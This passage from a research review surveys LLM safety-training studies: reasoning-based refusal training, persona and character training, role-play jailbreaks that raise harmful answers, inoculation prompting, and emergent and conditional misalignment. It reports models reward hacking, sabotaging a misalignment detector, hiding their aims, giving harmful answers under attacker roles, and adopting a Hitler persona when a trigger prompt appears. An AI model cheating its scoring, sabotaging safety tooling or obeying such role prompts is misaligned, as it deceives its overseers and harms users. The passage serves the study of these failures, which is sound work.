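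The early estimate accounted for much of the improvement on harder attacks. On a set of 250 jailbreaks, the R1-distilled 7B model gave harmful answers to 53.6% after the supervised training alone and 18.8% after the full method. The attacks that still succeed point to a limit of the approach. A model that decides before it thinks cannot use its thinking to uncover a disguised request, such as the enciphered one that o1 had to decode. Deciding first suits openly harmful requests, but the model still needs to be able to revise its decision once it has understood a disguised one.

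### Rewarding safety reasoning

Reinforcement learning can reward reasoning about safety directly. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that was not already a reasoning model. They first fine-tuned it lightly on about 3,600 examples of R1 reasoning about harmful requests. The examples did not all have to be safe, because they were meant to give the model varied ways of thinking for reinforcement learning to select from.

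An early attempt used reinforcement learning on harmful requests alone. It failed because the score measured only whether the answer was harmless. A model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could get full marks by apologising, remarking that cocktails are sweet, or writing nothing, none of which requires reasoning. The score soon reached its maximum, the chains of thought got shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests too.

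Kim and colleagues therefore mixed in harmless requests and requests that only sound harmful, and scored them differently:

reward = format × safety score, for harmful requests

reward = format × helpfulness score, for harmless and ambiguous requests

The format term is 1 if the model wrote its reasoning in the required layout and 0 otherwise. The safety score comes from an automatic moderation tool that rates an answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and harassment. An answer scores 1 if every rating is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the highest rating. The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on human preferences, so needless refusals score badly. The model being trained is not told which score will apply, so it has to infer what kind of request it has received.

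The trained model reasoned at greater length about ambiguous requests than about clear ones. It balanced resisting attacks and answering harmless questions better than models trained in other ways on the same requests with a similar amount of computing, including supervised learning on reasoning and reinforcement learning without reasoning. It also balanced the two better than some 8-billion-parameter models, both defended and undefended. *Beyond SFT* (2025) likewise argues that reinforcement learning on a model's own current outputs generalises better than supervised training on fixed examples, and depends less on carefully chosen data.

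By contrast, Ri and colleagues tested six other training methods, including two based on preferences or reinforcement learning, and none reliably reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal. One method of supervised training on safety reasoning reduced GPT-OSS-20B's over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its harmful answers from 26.5% to 71.7%. They did not test Kim and colleagues' method. Their four models could also already reason, and some had already received safety training, whereas Kim and colleagues taught a small chat model reasoning and safety together.

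The two sets of results may differ less than they appear to. Kim and colleagues found that their training made the model's internal activity differ more between harmful and harmless requests. Learning to reason about safety may therefore improve the quick judgement the model makes before reasoning, which PreSafe trains directly. Running the trained model with its thinking switched off would show how much of the benefit depends on the thinking.

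### What visible reasoning can tell a developer

Developers also ask for reasoning so that they can check it, but a chain of thought may leave out what drove the answer. Ri and colleagues used other models to label each sentence of a chain of thought as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15–34% of the chains of thought ever switched between refusal and compliance. When one did, they had the model answer 100 times from just before the switch and 100 times from just after it. In 71–92% of cases the switch made no statistically significant difference to how often the model refused, usually because nearly all the answers already agreed. The switches that did make a difference almost always moved the answer in the direction of the text, so the reasoning can affect the answer. Ri and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies, by Boppana and colleagues and by Cox and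 colleagues, in which a model's internal activity often revealed its answer to an easy question at the start of its reasoning, though much less so for hard questions. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, models reached a wrong conclusion in their visible reasoning and then gave the right answer. A paragraph in which the bank's assistant weighs a customer's privacy is therefore weak evidence that privacy decided the outcome. The bank would learn more by changing one detail of the request, such as whether the address belongs to a customer or a branch, and checking whether the answer changes.

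## Does giving a model a persona still change how it behaves?

Users give models expert roles, such as "You are a mathematical expert", hoping for more accurate answers. Developers describe a careful, honest character to make the model behave more safely, as Askell and colleagues did in 2021. Attackers assign roles such as a violent extremist to get answers that the usual assistant would refuse to give. Expert roles add little accuracy on average. A character trained into the weights holds up better than one described in a prompt, but an attacker's role can still displace it, at least in open models.

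### Expert roles

In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues gave nine open chat models expert roles on 27 sets of questions about maths, reasoning and factual knowledge. Some roles, such as an expert in biology, stayed the same for a whole set. For others, a language model picked an expert to suit each question at three levels of specificity, such as history, ancient history and Minoan civilization.

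Accuracy rose or showed no significant change in 78–100% of the sets, depending on the model and the kind of role. Clear gains were less common. Llama-3.1-70B improved in 37% of the sets when its role had the middle level of detail. When Gemma-2-27B was given a narrow specialist role, it got worse in 22% of the sets and improved in half as many. Across all models and tasks, the more specialised roles produced small but significant gains, while the fixed roles that most people would write did not.

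Irrelevant details did more damage. Telling a model its name or favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the worst result from twelve names or six colours, which makes a drop easier to find by chance, but the average loss was also significant. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details helped only the largest models, with at least 70 billion weights.

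A persona can change more than a model's accuracy. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reports research in which the models most heavily trained to follow instructions gained the most in safety and tone from a persona but lost the most factual accuracy. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) scores the benefits of a professional role, such as expert reasoning, separately from drawbacks such as unsupported real-world detail.

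### Persona prompts after RLVR

If training to follow instructions makes a model more responsive to personas, RLVR may do the opposite, because it rewards a right answer whatever character gives it. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, measured this with a persona stability score:

stability = accuracy with the worst persona / accuracy with the best persona

The researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths problems in several ways, then tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. The 16 test personas included a maths expert, a carpenter, a kindergartener and someone "dumb and lazy". A score of 1 means accuracy is the same with every persona.

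Ordinary RLVR used no personas during training. In PerMix-RLVR, each training problem came with a persona drawn at random from 25 others, including a poet, a detective and Harry Potter. The reward still depended only on the final answer. Two language models also judged how consistently each trained model kept its assigned identity in role-play, on a five-point scale. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Stability | Role-play consistency |
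|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.6 | 46.0 | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| SFT | 30.3 | 37.2 | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| RLVR | 34.0 | 49.6 | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| RLVR with mixed personas | 41.0 | 48.6 | 0.818 | 3.41 |

(The stability scores are slightly lower than the accuracy columns imply, probably because Oh and colleagues calculated them for each run and then averaged them.)

Ordinary RLVR made accuracy only a little more stable. Mixing in personas helped much more, mainly by raising accuracy with the worst persona. Stability is not enough by itself. The model in the SFT row was stable partly because it had become less accurate with the best persona, and it was also the worst at staying in character.

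A low stability score can also mean that the model is doing what the prompt asks. When Oh and colleagues gave the original model the persona of a kindergartener and asked it for the distance between two points, it answered incorrectly but in character, saying that its teacher had taught it only the numbers 1 to 10.

The evidence that RLVR weakens role-play is thin. The consistency scores look like averages of 32 whole-number ratings, one from each judge for each persona. If so, the drop from 3.19 to 3.06 is four rating points in total, which could easily be chance. The score for speaking in character fell further, from 2.44 to 2.13, and mixing in personas prevented that drop. But the average over all five role-play measures was slightly higher after ordinary RLVR than before it.

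The gain in stability did not carry over to coding either. On easy coding problems, stability was 0.741 before training, 0.721 after ordinary RLVR and 0.767 after RLVR with mixed personas. Training without reinforcement learning can also produce stable accuracy in maths. The same model had a stability score of 0.839 after training on answers that a larger Qwen model had written in character.

Comparisons between released models fit the same pattern. Oh and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models, which Alibaba trained with RLVR or distilled from models trained that way, were more stable than the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. When Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B both played the kindergartener, a judge found Llama more childlike in 50% of comparisons and Qwen in 33%. These results are harder to interpret because the families differ in far more than their use of RLVR, and because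 larger models were generally more stable within each family.

### RLVR as a filter on styles

Oh and colleagues explain their results with a simplified model in which a persona prompt changes the mix of styles a model writes in, and RLVR then favours the styles that tend to produce right answers. For a problem x and a style s:

new probability of s ∝ old probability of s × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ(s, x)]

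Here μ(s, x) is the original model's chance of solving problem x in style s. β sets the strength of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original, so a smaller β means a stronger filter. If a style never produces the right answer, the term in brackets equals 1, its lowest possible value.

Suppose a model playing a kindergartener counts on its fingers in 80% of its answers and uses algebra in the rest. Counting solves the problem 10% of the time and algebra 60%. If e^(1/β) is 20, the bracketed terms are 2.9 for counting and 12.4 for algebra. After training, the model counts in 48% of its answers and uses algebra in 52%. Its accuracy rises from 20% to 83%, because it uses algebra more often and because training also makes correct attempts more likely within each style. A persona that always uses algebra would improve from 60% to 97%. The ratio of the kindergartener's accuracy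 to the algebra persona's therefore rises from 0.33 to 0.86, although the kindergartener still counts on its fingers in nearly half of its answers.

This calculation applies to training with the persona prompt present. Ordinary RLVR adjusts only the styles the model uses by default, so it may not prepare the model for the styles a persona brings out. Oh and colleagues say this is why mixing personas into training works better. They acknowledge that real models do not separate style from reasoning so neatly.

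After training with mixed personas, persona prompts still changed the model's manner but had much less effect on its accuracy. An expert role becomes redundant if the model already solves problems as well without it, while a character prompt fails if the model stops playing the character, which may have begun to happen after ordinary RLVR. The results do not show that persona prompts have become redundant or stopped working altogether.

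The evidence comes from maths, coding and role-play, so it only suggests what RLVR would do to a safety persona. The only safety measure, a role-play score for avoiding toxic replies when provoked, rose from 2.91 to 3.25 after ordinary RLVR but only to 3.03 with mixed personas. A model that plays characters more faithfully may therefore also be easier to provoke.

The filter is a specific reason to worry about a persona such as "a careful, honest assistant who admits what you do not know". On a maths problem, a guess sometimes earns the reward and "I don't know" never does, so training that rewards only right answers would favour guessing, even with the persona prompt present. A developer could reduce that pressure by giving some reward for admitting uncertainty.

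### Training a character into the weights

Developers can also train the character itself. Anthropic and OpenAI do this with their commercial models but have not published the full procedure. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version in *Open Character Training* and tried it on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They trained 11 characters, including a humorous one, a loving one, one devoted to the flourishing of humanity and one that gives subtly harmful advice.

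They first wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character, which they call its constitution. The humorous character's constitution, for example, includes a statement that it isn't afraid to tease gently. A larger model with the constitution in its system prompt then answered a range of requests in character, and the model being trained answered the same requests without that prompt. They then trained the model to prefer the in-character answers to its own, using direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This is close to context distillation, except that the model also learns which answers to avoid.

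In the last stage, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and had 2,000 conversations with another copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned it on these texts, which add details missing from the constitution.

Researchers tested how firmly models kept an assigned character by adding instructions to stop acting, such as telling the model to answer in whatever way "feels true to your real identity". A classifier then tried to tell which of the 11 characters had written each answer. Models that had the character only in a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity towards a trait as it writes, preserved the character well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training preserved it best on average.

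The test is somewhat unfair to system prompts, because a prompted model that drops its role is obeying the latest instruction. But it does show which character each model defaults to, and a developer would want that default to be safe. The final stage of training made a clear difference. When the trained Llama model had to continue from a first answer given by the original model, the classifier's score for recognising the character was 0.79 (out of 1) without the self-written data and 0.95 with it.

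Maiya and colleagues also report that the trained models wrote more coherently than prompted ones. A judge model picked the trained models' answers in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. But the same model had written the in-character training answers, so it may have been biased towards its own style. Maiya and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as small except for the harmful character, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47.5% with both the loving and the flourishing characters.

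A model can play a character convincingly without defending the character's beliefs when challenged. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights to play historical figures. For each figure, they inserted a false belief into the model's answer, such as Darwin's probable belief in an aether that carries light, and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers gave the right name and background 98% of the time but defended the false belief only 14% of the time. Models given Open Character Training defended it 62% of the time.

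A persistent trained character helps only if the character is a good one. A model trained to be cautious might stay cautious under pressure, but Maiya and colleagues' method can also make a harmful character hard to dislodge. They measured whether the character persisted, but did not test whether the models refused harmful requests or whether a matching system prompt would still add anything after training.

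### Placing the character in pretraining

Character training normally starts after the model has learned from text full of other characters. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead introduced the character from the beginning. They added a short first-person comment to about 10% of the pretraining documents, made up of all those a classifier had marked as harmful and a similar quantity of harmless text. Another model wrote the comments, judging the text against a written constitution.

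They trained several versions of a model with 3 billion weights, with the comments included throughout pretraining, only near the end, at both points, or not at all. Every version then had the same post-training, in which the assistant answered in the voice of the character from the comments.

Adding comments early in training mattered for the model's values. In moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the model with comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one with only late comments. The gap was only about 4 points in smaller models trained on less text. Late comments alone did not improve these choices at all. But they worked at least as well as early comments for resisting jailbreaks, so a developer concerned only with refusals may not need to add comments from the start of training.

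The benefit depended on post-training that matched the character, a link that Minder and colleagues call persona binding. When they post-trained the models on ordinary answers instead, most of the advantage on moral dilemmas disappeared. Changing only the marker that introduces the assistant's turn broke the resistance to jailbreaks. After further training on chemistry texts, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the version. Mixing 5% safety examples into the chemistry training prevented this increase.

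Minder and colleagues measured values by the probabilities the models gave to multiple-choice options, which may not match what the models would do when acting freely. They also leave open whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, so early placement has not yet been shown to counter the weakening that RLVR might cause.

### Roles that displace the assistant

A role prompt can undo much of the safe behaviour that training has put in place. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and its research fellows, tested three open models on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a role chosen to make the model answer it. One role was an eco-extremist who promotes violence. The models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without a role, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with one.

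To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers recorded their internal activity while they played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and while they answered as themselves. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

axis = average activity as the default assistant − average activity across the other characters

The more a model's activity points along this axis, the closer the model is to its usual character. Pushing the models towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers, often by making them answer the same question in a harmless way. Moving away from the assistant end does not always cause harm. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

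The axis extends Anthropic's earlier work on persona vectors, which are similar directions for single traits such as sycophancy. Developers can use persona vectors to detect character changes caused by fine-tuning, or to counteract such changes during training. Lu and colleagues found a similar axis in base models, where it was associated with helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants. They conclude that post-training steers a model towards one region of an existing space of characters, but ties it there only loosely.

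Their remedy, activation capping, stops the model from moving too far from the assistant. At certain layers, a program adjusts the internal activity h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The axis is v, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h points along it, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose v has length 1. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 2 and τ is 5, the program adds 3v to h, which raises the value to 5. If the value is already above 5, nothing changes. In the two models tested, capping cut harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without reducing general ability. At the success rates above, more than a quarter of the attacks would still work. Capping also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a business renting a model does not have.

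The tested models were not the strongest available, and none used a chain of thought, so the attack rates may not apply to current commercial systems. The results do show that a low rate of harm without a role prompt is weak evidence of a low rate with one.

### Drift in long conversations

The assistant can also slip out of character without an attack. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with no system prompt. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing. They moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama 3.3 70B and spoke of leaving the world behind. The model endorsed this and failed to recognise an emergency.

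The latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis much better than it predicted the change from the previous turn. The topic of conversation can therefore move a model back toward the assistant persona as well as away from it. A Qwen model playing a broker of inside information became more like the assistant as the user asked ordinary how-to questions, and it then refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.

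This may partly explain why the claude.ai system prompt, described earlier, helped so much in Anthropic's long conversations about self-harm. The prompt stays in the context when the user's messages start to pull the model away from its character. However, the prompt contains specific safety instructions as well as a character.

Prompted characters can fade too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a Llama 2 model drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. More recent models do better in fiction. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models acting out long stories from written character descriptions typically stayed in character throughout. Without the descriptions, they first inferred the character from the story and then gradually lost it.

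The descriptions also changed what the characters did. In about a quarter of decisions, the description and the model's own tendency pointed to different actions. In those cases, characters followed the description between 54% and 68% of the time in five of the models, but only 36% of the time in Gemini. The researchers excluded characters that had failed an initial check (17% to 34%, depending on the model), so these figures somewhat overstate the effect. Still, persona prompts clearly have a large effect on recent models when the task allows character to affect the response.

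### A style that spread from one personality

Training with a persona prompt can also affect the model when the prompt is absent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in their answers. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. OpenAI had trained the models to follow that prompt by rewarding a nerdy style, and the reward turned out to favour answers that mentioned creatures.

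The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses. But when OpenAI tracked mentions during training, they rose by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the company had applied the reward only when the prompt was present.

OpenAI concludes that the style transferred from the Nerdy training. It suggests that later training reinforced the habit, because some of the models' own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, became examples for supervised fine-tuning. A more serious trait could spread the same way. For example, if a company rewarded flattery only in an optional "supportive friend" personality, its ordinary assistant might become more flattering too. Testing each personality only with its own prompt would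 miss this.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it still had the habit of mentioning goblins when employees began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress the habit.

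## Can a prompt used only during training make the model safer?

A prompt used only during training can often make the model safer. A habit trained under one prompt can spread to conversations without it, as happened when OpenAI's training rewarded mentions of goblins under one system prompt. Inoculation prompting tries to stop unwanted behaviour from spreading like this. The developer adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the behaviour, then removes the instruction before deployment. In most experiments, the model then misbehaves far less than one trained on the same data without the instruction, but some of the misbehaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the removed instruction.

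### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. In the usual test, the model answers eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and a second model scores the answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

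Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. These models seemed well behaved on the usual test. Only the requests differed between the two datasets, so their wording explains the difference in behaviour. Supplying insecure code for a class doesn't suggest malice the way giving it to someone without telling them does.

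### How inoculation prompting works

Two teams turned this observation into a general method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it on a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish capitals. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish but no longer in capitals.

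Tan and colleagues explain this in terms of surprise. Supervised training changes a model most when an example contains something the model did not expect. In the simplest case, a choice between two behaviours, one training step raises the log-odds of the behaviour in the example by:

step size × (1 − p)

where p is the probability the model already gave to that behaviour. These are invented figures for the Spanish example:

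| Training prompt | Spanish: p | Spanish: 1 − p | Capitals: p | Capitals: 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.99 | 1% | 0.99 |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 95% | 0.05 | 1% | 0.99 |

The instruction already makes the model likely to write in Spanish, so training does little to make Spanish its default. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn to use them. But it learns this with the instruction present, and the habit has to carry over to conversations without it. In GPT-4.1 the habit carried over only partly, so inoculating against Spanish also weakened the use of capitals.

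Another experiment supports the explanation. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, the prompt "You are Bob" protected against Spanish about as well as the direct instruction. It had no such effect before the model learned about Bob. A similar test with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

For emergent misalignment, the instruction used in training was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." It greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on reward hacking, and on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow habit, so the one trained on insecure code kept writing it without the instruction. A developer who wants to prevent that habit too needs an instruction that targets it, or better data.

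The instruction has to describe the unwanted behaviour. A placebo that mentioned writing code but not the errors gave no protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut the share of misaligned answers from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion weights. Prompts that described the trait did better than placebos.

### Choosing the instruction

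The other founding paper asked which instructions work best. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on four kinds of flawed data. For each candidate instruction, they measured how strongly it brought out the fault before training and how well it prevented the fault afterwards. The last column gives the correlation between the two:

| Task | Fault in the training data | What the instruction told the model | Correlation |
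|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Code passes only the test shown | Write code that works only on that test | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambience always score high | Rate those reviews higher | 0.90 |
| Greatest common divisors | Model always agrees with the user | Treat the user's answer as correct | 0.57 |
| Replies on Reddit | Persuasive but abusive | Write a mean reply | 0.69 |

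The coding correlation comes from Mixtral, a model already trained to follow instructions. The method for choosing prompts failed on a base Qwen model, because none of the instructions made it cheat before training. After training with two of the four instructions, that model still wrote more correct programs than before, although every training example was a hack. It could still learn Python syntax and how to follow a request from those examples.

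Wichers and colleagues also compared inoculation with the method of Lyu and colleagues, who fine-tuned without a safety prompt and added one afterwards. Inoculation generally worked better, but the two methods suit different problems. Lyu and colleagues wanted to preserve the model's existing refusals while training on harmless data, whereas Wichers and colleagues trained on data that contained examples of the unwanted behaviour.

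The method is sensitive to wording. On the divisor task, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a version of the task rebuilt to prevent shortcuts, and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake. In that version, the model has to reject the false claim and give the right answer, so suppressing agreement is not enough.

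Safety training can interfere with inoculation prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that these prompts often failed to bring out bad behaviour before fine-tuning, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. A prompt that the model refuses to follow does little to make the bad examples less surprising. The researchers tried ten rewordings and chose "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor", which brought out more misalignment.

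Inoculation had drawbacks too. In preliminary tests on the coding and Reddit data, it seemed to work less well with longer training. It also made two of the six models tested more willing to misbehave when asked to. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

### Permission and prohibition in reinforcement learning

Both founding papers used supervised fine-tuning. A month later, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reported results from reinforcement learning similar to the company's own. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat its scoring programs, then trained it on real programming tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also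 began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and hide its aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues report that a misaligned model behaved well in chat after ordinary safety training (RLHF on chat conversations), but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some agent tasks.

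The researchers then varied what the system prompt said about reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Models trained with strict warnings against it became far more misaligned than models trained with prompts that allowed or encouraged it. Permitting reward hacking reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%.

The likely reason is that rewarding a model for cheating when the prompt forbids it also teaches the model to disobey, as noted earlier for coding agents, and this disobedience can spread to other rules. If the prompt permits cheating, the same cheat breaks no rule. A prohibition could still work in training if it prevented all cheating, or if the scoring program caught every cheat, because the model would then never be rewarded for disobeying.

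This result concerns prompts used in training. When a model is in use, telling it not to cheat usually reduces cheating, as the tests of coding agents showed. The inoculated models, which had permission to cheat during training, still learned to hack their tests, so a developer who wants honest code still has to fix the scoring. The benefit was that the cheating did not lead to other kinds of misbehaviour.

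Researchers disagree about why permission works. The original idea was that the instructions should match what training rewards, so that the model stays obedient. A member of the Wichers team, commenting on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, now favours the explanation that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training would not strengthen a cheating persona. Under the first explanation, the prompt should accurately describe what the scoring allows, while under the second it should use whatever wording brings out the worst behaviour.

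*Alex Mallen's Shortform* raises the question of why general permission to cheat worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while the best prompts in supervised fine-tuning named the exact fault. One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers after reading the permission, so any cheating already fits the prompt. In supervised fine-tuning the answers may come from elsewhere, and only a specific prompt would make them unsurprising to the model.

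### Recontextualisation

Permitting a behaviour while the model generates its answers has an obvious drawback. As Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, note, it can make the model learn to hack sooner. Recontextualisation, a method from Azarbal and colleagues, avoids this by using different prompts for generating and for training:

| Method | Prompt while the model writes its answers | Prompt while training changes the weights |
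|---|---|---|
| Inoculation in reinforcement learning | Permits cheating | Permits cheating |
| Recontextualisation | Discourages cheating | Permits cheating |

Suppose a coding model writes its answers under the instruction "Solve the problem properly, without special-casing the tests." Most of the answers will be honest. The developer then trains the model on them as if the instruction had been "Special-casing the tests is fine." The model learns to write honest code even when the prompt allows it to cheat. This resembles context distillation, except that the developer replaces the original instruction with one that permits cheating instead of deleting it.

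Changing the prompt after the answers have been generated does not always help. MacDiarmid and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of finished training episodes to say that hacking was acceptable, then used the episodes for supervised fine-tuning. The model still became misaligned, especially on agent tasks. Recontextualisation may work better because it starts from mostly good answers, while the rewritten episodes contained hacks.

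### Conditional misalignment

All these results come from testing the model without its training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also tested models with prompts similar to the one used in training. They found emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt shares features with the training data, which they call conditional misalignment.

Training without inoculation can also produce a model that looks safe on the usual questions but gives misaligned answers when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o trained on a mix of ordinary chat and 20% insecure code also looked safe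 on the usual questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt asked it to fill in a code template. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour worked better than mixing. Only 0.41% of that model's answers were misaligned with the code template, though this was still higher than the rate without the template.

For inoculated versions of GPT-4.1, these are the rates of misaligned answers when the training data came from elsewhere:

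| Training data | Instruction during training | Without a prompt | With the instruction or a similar one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Varied requests for teaching material | Near 0 | 7.1% |
| Insecure code | "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | Near 0 | Up to 31% |
| Facts matching Hitler's life | "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | 6% | 13% |
| Wrong answers to trivia questions | Give obviously wrong answers to trivia | Near 0 | 21.6% |

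After inoculation on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers even under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "You are a truthful assistant". This is more worrying than getting misaligned answers from "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which asks for them. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

The Hitler data show the change most clearly. They consist of 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer (Wagner), mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions has a distinctive formatting instruction, which works as a trigger. With that formatting, the researchers asked the finished models their name and counted the answers containing "Hitler":

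| | Tested without the roleplaying instruction | Tested with it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without it | 31% | 0% |
| Trained with it | Close to 0 in most models | Nearly 100% |

(The inoculation failed in one of ten training runs, which Dubiński and colleagues left out of this comparison.)

Inoculation moved the Hitler persona from answers given without the training instruction to answers given with it, and made it much more reliable there. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona at a substantial rate, although it means the opposite, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced it in up to 90% of answers from some models and none from others. This last prompt is weaker evidence about inoculation because it also raised the rate in models trained without any instruction, from 31% to 69%.

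A second instruction, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might, had much narrower effects. The Hitler persona returned only with the instruction itself (90%) or close paraphrases. The range of prompts that trigger the persona therefore depends on the instruction's wording, and a developer can't predict it from the meaning alone.

### On-policy data and reasoning traces

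Anthropic's models learn from their own answers during reinforcement learning, whereas the examples in the first table above came from elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues therefore compared on-policy with off-policy data. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers with the training instruction, or a close match to it, restored:

| Model and training data | Answers from another model | The model's own answers |
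|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for teaching | 3.3 | 1.3 |

Training on a model's own answers (on-policy data) instead of another model's helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek a great deal. For GPT-4.1 on the trivia data, it also removed misalignment under a harmless variant of the instruction and under one with the opposite meaning. It barely helped Qwen on the trivia data unless the other model's answers were very different from Qwen's own. When a stricter filter increased that difference, Qwen's misalignment rate was 11.5% after training on the other model's answers and 2.3% after training on its own.

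A more gradual test gave a similar result. The researchers collected wrong trivia answers from five models and ranked them by their probability under the model being trained. DeepSeek's rate under the restored instruction was 0.2% with the most probable answers and as high as 8.7% with less probable ones. Qwen's rose from 2.7% to 15.8%. This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation, since an improbable answer remains improbable even when the model has the instruction.

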